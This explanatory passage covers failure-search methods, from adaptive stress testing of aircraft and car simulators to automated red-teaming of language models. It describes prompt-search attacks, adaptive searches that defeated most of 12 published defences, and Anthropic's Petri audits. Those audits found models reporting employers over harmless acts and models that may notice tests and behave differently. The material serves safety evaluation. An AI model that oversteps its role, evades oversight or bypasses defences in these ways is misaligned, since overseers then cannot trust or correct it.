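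### Searching a simulator for the likeliest failure

Structural engineers call the likeliest combination of conditions that makes a structure fail its "design point". Finding it is harder for a system that acts over time, such as an aircraft or a self-driving car, because the failure depends on a whole sequence of events. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed *adaptive stress testing* for such systems in 2015. A search algorithm controls the random events in a simulator, such as other vehicles' movements or errors in sensor readings, and looks for the sequence that maximises

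log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T), subject to the run ending in failure

Here *p* is the probability of each random event given what has happened so far. If the events follow a normal distribution, this is the same as minimising the sum of their squared distances from the mean.

Suppose a car will hit a pedestrian if one sensor reading is wrong by 4 standard deviations, or if five successive readings are each wrong by 1.5. The squared errors total 16 in the first case and 11.25 in the second, so the run of small errors is about 11 times as likely. A tester who tried only one large fault at a time would miss the more likely failure.

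The algorithm is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for causing a failure, some credit for coming close, and a penalty for each unlikely event it uses. It can be used without knowing how the system under test works. Lee and colleagues used the method on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision, and found sequences of manoeuvres that led to near misses between simulated aircraft. They also looked for cases in which the new system failed and the older one did not. Such cases matter to a regulator deciding whether to approve a replacement.

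In 2018 Mark Koren and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car approaching pedestrians at a crossing. A year later, Anthony Corso and colleagues reported that such searches tended to return accidents no driver could have avoided, and to keep finding the same kind of accident. They changed the reward to favour accidents that were the car's fault and differed from earlier ones, and the search then found a wider range of useful failures.

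The same approach could expose the risk in a trading strategy like that of Lo's second fictional fund, whose positions looked harmless. An evaluator who had the fund's trading rule could use an algorithm to vary the daily share prices and search for the most likely sequence that would ruin the fund. The search would probably find a long, steady fall in prices, during which the fund keeps buying.

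### Learning from weaker versions of the same agent

A search needs some sign that it is getting closer to failure. Near misses between aircraft are one such sign, but an agent that fails once in 100,000 runs may show none in the other 99,999. In 2018, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind addressed this by training a second network to predict failures, using earlier versions of the agent, which were less skilled and failed more often. They then tested the finished agent in the situations where the network predicted failure.

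They tried this on a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid body that had to avoid falling. Random testing could miss the failures completely, in some cases even with as much computation as it took to train the agent. The new method found failures several orders of magnitude faster, in minutes to hours instead of days. It also estimated how often the agent failed, using importance sampling to correct for the deliberate choice of difficult situations.

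The shortcut works if the finished agent's remaining weaknesses resemble those of its earlier versions. That is less likely when the agent learns a tail-risk strategy late in training. For instance, an early version that had not yet learned to skip backups would provide no examples of data loss caused by skipping them.

### Automated search on language models

Developers of language models now use other language models to search for failures. In 2025 Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues trained a model to write prompts that make another model give a particular harmful or false answer. The training favoured prompts that were effective and fluent, much as adaptive stress testing favours likely events. The search succeeded every time on part of a standard set of harmful requests.

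Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, searches for worrying behaviour in longer interactions. A tester describes a situation in a few sentences, and one model plays the users and simulates any software the tested model tries to operate. Another model reads and scores the transcripts. In a trial with 111 such descriptions and 14 models, some models tried to report their employer for wrongdoing even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as releasing clean water into the sea.

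This takes far less work than having people write and read every conversation, but the results depend on the model that does the scoring. The tested model may also detect that the situation is artificial and behave differently. A person or model still has to supply the situations, and Anthropic's audits, for example, had not included one like the misconfigured cybersecurity tests.

### When a search finds nothing

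When 1,000 random trials produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but it doesn't apply to a search that examines 1,000 situations and finds no failures, because those situations are not a random sample of real use. The search may have found none only because it was weak.

In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues showed how weak such searches can be. They re-examined 12 published defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models. In most of the original tests, attacks had almost never worked. When the researchers designed searches to suit each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

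A search that finds a failure proves that the failure is possible, at least in the simulator, but it doesn't show how often failures happen. Suppose the most likely path to disaster has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and 50,000 other paths each have a probability of 1 in 100 million. The total risk is about 1 in 2,000. A developer who saw only the most likely path would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 5,000, and blocking that path would hardly reduce it.

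Repairs can also be too narrow. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into a mistake involving stones arranged in a loop, a trap that amateurs can learn to use. KataGo's developers and others then trained KataGo on examples of the trap. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three kinds of defence. Some stopped the known attacks, but none stopped an opponent newly trained to beat them. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same loop.

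Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research had a somewhat better result in 2022 with a filter for descriptions of violence. Training it on failures that people had found doubled the time that people with a search tool needed to find a new one, from 13 minutes to 26.
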